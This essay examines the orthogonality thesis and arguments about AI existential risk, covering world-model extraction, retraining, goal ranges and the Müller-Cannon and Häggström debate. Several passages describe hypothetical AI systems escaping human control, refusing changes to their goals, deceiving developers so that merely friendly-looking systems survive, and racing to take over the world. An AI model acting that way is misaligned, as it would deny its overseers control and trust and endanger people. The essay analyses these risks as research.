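Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem and still fail at a new goal because it doesn't work out what its knowledge implies for that goal. An engineer would have to extract the model and connect it to a separate planner, much as Armstrong imagines connecting an Oracle to an AI with its own goals.

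Extraction can take a very large number of test goals. The formula n × A × S² gives about 195 million for a maze with 625 cells, five moves and 100 tries per goal. A search that halves the range of k each time would cut this to about 14 million. Since the maze has only 3,125 combinations of cell and move, exploring it directly would often be easier. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

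Small errors in the model can also ruin a long plan. Suppose a route has 50 moves that all have to work the first time, and each works 95% of the time. The chance of completing it is about 8%. If the model's estimate is 98% per move, the planner will calculate a 36% chance of success and may choose this route over a better one. That error of 0.03 per move is about the same as the lowest average error in the table of recovered models.

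Lu and colleagues tested planning in a maze of 625 cells. A standard search algorithm found the shortest route using a model built from the agent's limited experience. When the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, both placed at certified transitions, it took a nearly ideal route. When it had to write on a piece of paper with a pen, both placed at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically on the way and often got stuck in loops.

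Here the planner with a replaceable objective used the same knowledge for two objectives. Swapping the objective worked where the model was accurate and failed where it wasn't. The difference came from gaps in the agent's experience, as the narrow-training view predicts. Writing is no harder to set as a goal than opening a door, and the result would presumably have reversed if the researchers had exchanged the objects. But the model learned from exploration rather than from pursuing a goal, so the test can't show how well a model trained for one goal serves another. MuZero's model is closer to that case, and it was unreliable about actions its policy seldom took.

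### Retraining for a new goal

Instead of extracting a model, an engineer can continue training the agent on the new goal. How much training this takes depends on what the agent has stored. The memorising policy for cells 1 to 10 has 100 entries and needs 300 more to cover every start and goal in the corridor. The planner with a learned map needs to learn only 31 moves to serve all the new goals. These are the three moves in each of cells 11 to 20 and the step right out of cell 10.

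Pretrained agents usually learn a new goal faster than agents starting from scratch, as the XLand agent did, although the pretrained agent was slower on one Kinetix puzzle. A head start doesn't prove that an agent has a world model, because it may come from skills that help with almost any task, such as recognising objects or controlling its limbs. Slow relearning doesn't prove that an agent lacks knowledge, because old habits can keep it from the experience it needs. For example, an agent that has learned never to go past cell 10 will collect no data about cell 11, while an untrained agent will sometimes reach it by chance.

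The comparisons of retrained agents with beginners can't separate the effect of the original goal from the effect of experience, because the two groups differ in both. A more informative experiment would start with two agents that have had exactly the same experience, one trained to pursue a single goal and the other trained only to predict what happens next. Researchers would give both the same new goal, plan with whatever model they could recover from each, and measure how much further training each needed. If the agent trained on a goal did worse, the cause would be its original goal, not a lack of experience.

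Lu and colleagues suggest concentrating training on bottlenecks, the few transitions that most successful routes must pass through. If they are right, how much retraining a new goal requires depends largely on how many of its bottlenecks the agent has already mastered. An agent that has learned to fetch a key and open a door would need little more training to fetch anything from the room behind it, but might need much more to reach an equally simple goal across a river.

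## Which version of the thesis arguments about AI risk need

The existence claim holds even if trained agents have very little knowledge that can be used for a new goal. Whether the existence claim is enough depends on what people use the thesis for. They mainly use it to argue that advanced AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

### Where the thesis enters the argument

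Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which is meant to rule out the reply that a system clever enough to escape our control would also be clever enough to see what is right and do it. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a version of this reply, in which any sufficiently smart entity would recognise certain objective morals as correct and adopt them. According to a comment under *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, such views were surprisingly popular when the classic arguments about AI risk appeared, and the orthogonality thesis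 destroyed them.

The hopeful reply is that intelligence by itself brings good aims. This claim covers every sufficiently intelligent AI, so one possible counterexample, such as a paperclip maximiser, refutes it even if nobody would ever build one. The reply then gives no reason to expect real systems to be good, though they might be good for some other reason, such as careful training.

The existence claim, that a capable AI could have harmful goals, doesn't show that one probably will. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI and a 40% chance that people couldn't control it. If one such system in a hundred would have harmful goals, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.2%. If half of them would, it is 10%. The existence claim is true in both cases, and would still be true if training never produced a harmful system. The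 size of the risk depends on how developers train their systems and which goals that training tends to produce. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this kind of argument and gives a probability for each premise, which can't be derived from the existence claim alone.

Arbital concludes from the thesis that people can build a nice AI, but that they can also get it wrong, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. Both conclusions are about what human developers can do, so the existence claim doesn't establish them. They need what the article calls "implementation dependence", the claim that the methods available to people are varied enough to produce both kinds of AI. This is close to the trainability claim, and the article treats it as the core of the policy argument.

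### Possible and probable

In a footnote, Bostrom himself distinguishes what is possible from what would be practically easy. But in the same paper he writes that it would be easier to create an AI that counts sand or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. The thesis doesn't support this claim about difficulty. It may well be true, but it needs its own argument.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, by Sasha Cooper, criticizes arguments that slide from what is possible to what is likely. In its extreme form, the argument is that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all goals and an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its goals, so a superintelligence will almost certainly have an incompatible one. This would follow if training picked goals at random from the whole range, but no known method does. Cooper points to a paper on food security that calls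 an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom's work in support.

Cooper also polled readers about the thesis. In one poll, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and a comment on the second poll may have influenced the answers, so the polls show little except that some readers take the thesis to be about probability.

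Cooper's best reason for expecting intelligence and good goals to go together is that nearly all developers would prefer an AI that doesn't destroy the world, which doesn't depend on moral insight. If human-compatible goals are about as easy to instil as any others, most capable systems may have them, however many other goals are possible. A comment under *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* usefully asks how probable a set of values is given the conditions in which the agent developed. Emergent misalignment, where narrow training on insecure code changed a language model's behaviour far beyond that task, is evidence about that probability in a way that the silliness of a paperclip goal is not.

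Some people need to show only that the risk deserves attention. Müller and Cannon note that even a very small chance of extinction is worth discussing. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, their online summary of the paper, concludes that a superintelligence "might have a goal" at odds with human existence. "Might" could mean that nothing rules this out, which is all the existence claim supports, or that there is a real chance of it, which depends on what people are likely to build.

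Ben Garfinkel, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supports work on AI safety but thinks the classic arguments have received too little scrutiny, given the money and careers that depend on them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He also defined a "process" version of the orthogonality thesis, under which giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes. One of the exceptions he gives is OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2.

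Limited goal ranges are further evidence against the process version. Training taught a robot to grasp a mug, but only with the plate in certain positions. Failures outside an agent's goal range therefore matter to any argument that needs the process version, though a defender of the existence claim can treat them as irrelevant.

### Whether competition would favour certain goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, makes an argument about probability. It grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but disputes the expectation that an AI which keeps improving itself would remain devoted to a simple goal it picked up by accident in training.

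The argument, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, is that such devotion puts an AI at a competitive disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a rough human category for bits of bent wire, so the AI has to keep translating it into new terms as its physics improves. The AI must also keep treating paperclips as the point of everything after learning that the goal was an accident, and must refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake avoids these burdens, so agents of that kind should win over time.

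The essay doesn't estimate how much less efficient the paperclip maximiser would be, and a great deal depends on that. Suppose its resources grow by 9.5% in each period and its rival's by 10%. After 100 periods the rival has about 1.6 times as much, which may not be decisive. After 1,000 it has about 95 times as much. Selection would therefore remove even a slightly inefficient goal, but only if the competition lasts long enough.

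The essay acknowledges that this might not last, because a system with a silly goal could gain a decisive lead early and suppress all its rivals. The essay's answer is that staying in control is itself a hard problem. The system would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict, so the pressure towards greater intelligence would never stop. But a paperclip maximiser could respond to that pressure by seeking intelligence as a means to its goal. Without rivals, it would not be at a disadvantage for being slightly less efficient than an agent with a different final goal.

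Competition may not favour intelligence. A commenter points out that ants thrive because they are closely adapted to their surroundings, and suggests that huge numbers of simple programs that mutate quickly and copy themselves using few resources might outcompete a few intelligent agents.

Other readers replied that the essay attacks a claim nobody holds. One wrote that both the weak and the strong forms of the thesis are about building a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, and that neither implies the trivially false claim that every goal is equally likely to emerge when minds grow in competition. Another complained that the essay switches between what we should expect a superintelligence to do and what it could do.

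These replies are right about the existence claim, which the essay accepts, but less convincing about the no-extra-difficulty claim. According to Arbital, special difficulties in continuing to pursue a goal, or in designing successors that share it, would contradict the thesis if they arose for every goal except being nice to all sapient life. The essay alleges such difficulties for every goal except intelligence and its close relatives. If it is right, an agent that wants paperclips faces difficulties beyond those of making them, at least over a long enough future. Cooper's polls also suggest that some people hold the claim about probability, even if the thesis's main defenders don't.

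The experiments on goal ranges can't settle this dispute, because none of the agents had to protect a final goal while redesigning itself. The essay lists findings that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes. Even if the argument is correct, it offers people little comfort, because an AI devoted to its own intelligence might be entirely indifferent to human survival, and the essay doesn't claim otherwise.

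### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object instead that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is about general intelligence, the full set of human abilities and more, because an AI would need these to escape human control. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. They accept both premises when read this way, but then the conclusion doesn't follow, because what is true of one kind of intelligence may not be true of the other.

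The argument could use the same sense of intelligence in both premises, but they think one premise then fails. If both are about general intelligence, the problem is that people can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system that far exceeds people in almost every respect should be able to do this too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is that a chess program can play better than any human and still know nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and notice, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They see no reason why a system that can do this would not also ask whether winning is worth it.

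They illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary superintelligent Go player. In the usual story, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but it can't think that world domination would involve suffering, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second.

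In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström denies that there is any such line. He argues that a superintelligent Go player could consider every one of these thoughts, though it might not accept them. Take the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, the statement is false, and a clever system will reject it. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the system can agree that the statement is true and not care.

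Häggström, like Dung, also argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could reconsider its goal and still keep it, since switching would usually mean fewer paperclips. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximiser then switches because doing so results in more paperclips.

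Häggström admits that this defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal by which it judges everything else. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them were enough to make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Bostrom had already suggested that even then, an agent might plan very well but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths.

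Häggström's answer successfully defends the existence claim, since an agent that judges everything by one fixed standard is conceivable. It doesn't show that training produces such agents. A goal-conditioned policy may have no final goal apart from the one it is given as input, and if it doesn't plan, it can't predict that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

Even if an agent could have any final goal, that wouldn't settle how it would pursue the goal. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* claims that David Hume's argument, that facts alone don't tell anyone what to value, is strong for final goals but weak for the process of pursuing them. The harm in the paperclip story comes from the means, so an AI that wanted paperclips but had learned to respect people along the way would be much less dangerous. The Orthogonality Thesis allows for such an AI but doesn't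 make one likely.

### Whether a narrow agent counts as intelligent

An agent with a narrow goal range is not highly intelligent in the general sense. Müller and Cannon quote two definitions of intelligence in the instrumental sense that give different answers for such an agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants. The memorising policy in the corridor meets this definition perfectly if all it wants is to be in cell 8 and it starts in one of the first ten cells. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The policy does badly by this definition because it fails beyond cell 10.

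A definition of intelligence that counts the memorising policy as highly intelligent is too lenient to be useful here. Under any stricter definition, the agents that fumble mugs are not highly intelligent, so their inability to pursue some goals is not a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis.

Such systems also differ from the superintelligent AI in the risk argument, which would need a wide range of intermediate goals, as a paperclip maker would. If AlphaGo+++ had been trained only on Go, it could neither rob a bank nor worry about suffering.

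This narrows Müller and Cannon's disagreement with Häggström to whether an agent that can pursue so many intermediate goals would also come to question its final one. Experiments that give an agent a new target position don't test this, because they change the instruction and measure whether the agent reaches the target. An informative test would start with a broadly competent agent whose final goal is known and check whether it keeps that goal as it becomes more capable.

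### If competence really is tied to training goals

If the third view of limited goal ranges is right, capable systems can pursue only goals close to those they trained on. This sounds reassuring at first, because a system trained to give medical advice would be bad at seizing power, and nobody would have to worry about a superintelligence with a goal wholly unlike anything in its training. Bostrom suggests that one way to predict a superintelligence's behavior is to know which goal its designers succeeded in giving it, and a tight link between competence and training goals would make this easier.

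But companies want systems that can do almost any job, so the training goals of the most capable systems are likely to include persuading people, acquiring resources and getting round obstacles. Capabilities would also be linked to the goals that training actually rewarded, which may differ from what the designers had in mind. A system that competently pursues a slightly wrong goal could do great harm without being anything like a paperclip maximiser. People who wanted a harmful system could also train one on harmful goals.

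The link could also favour good goals directly. According to a comment under *Orthogonality is expensive*, the argument for disaster would fail if human-aligned values correlated strongly enough with AI performance. The comment suggests this could happen if progress is slow, AIs don't deceive anyone, and developers delete those that misbehave, so that friendly systems survive. If AIs did deceive developers, the same process would favour systems that merely look friendly.

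Christiano expects the link to work the other way. In the discussion under Arbital's article, he warns that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news". When he imagines the thesis failing, human values seem to him a much more likely casualty than paperclips. He offers three ways this could happen:

- Systems that simply want to spread their own influence may have a basic advantage. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, and it may take constant effort to stop some of them from working for their own proliferation instead of the agent's goal. An agent with simple values might be able to spend less on this.
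- Some useful algorithms may be good at pursuing sensory signals, such as rewards, and directing them towards anything else may use up a fixed share of an agent's resources.
- An agent's goal may have to shape its behaviour in detail, because general-purpose skill can't be pointed at a goal that isn't already built into it. Complicated goals would then cost at least slightly more than simple ones.

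The last of these is very close to the idea that competence is tied to training goals, and it makes things harder for people because their values are complicated. Showing that the orthogonality thesis is false therefore doesn't show that AI is safe. The risk falls if the thesis fails because all capable minds become good, but it rises and becomes harder to reduce if the thesis fails because capable minds can't easily have the goals people would choose for them.

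Christiano doubts that a small handicap would ruin a project's chances. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world and the more productive one wins. Luck typically raises or lowers a project's productivity by a factor of two. If the project with good values is 5% less productive, it still wins about 48% of the time. He calls this drop in its chances regrettable but not catastrophic, though the drop grows if the race lasts long enough for luck to average out. He also thinks people can easily underestimate a handicap, for example by calling an approach 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

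Häggström uses an idea he credits to Armstrong to describe cases between complete freedom and a single inevitable goal. Each possible goal is a point on a map, and an AI's goal is a marker that may move as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on what it wants. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the marker can come to rest almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it always ends up at the one correct morality. The marker might instead have a limited number of resting places, each of which draws in markers that start nearby.

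In that case, developers would have to find out which stable goals are acceptable to people and start the AI close enough to one of them. If goals near the training goals are stable, this mostly requires choosing the training well. If Christiano's fears are right, the acceptable stable goals may be few or hard to reach. If the selection essay is right, there is only one stable goal in the long run, the pursuit of intelligence itself.
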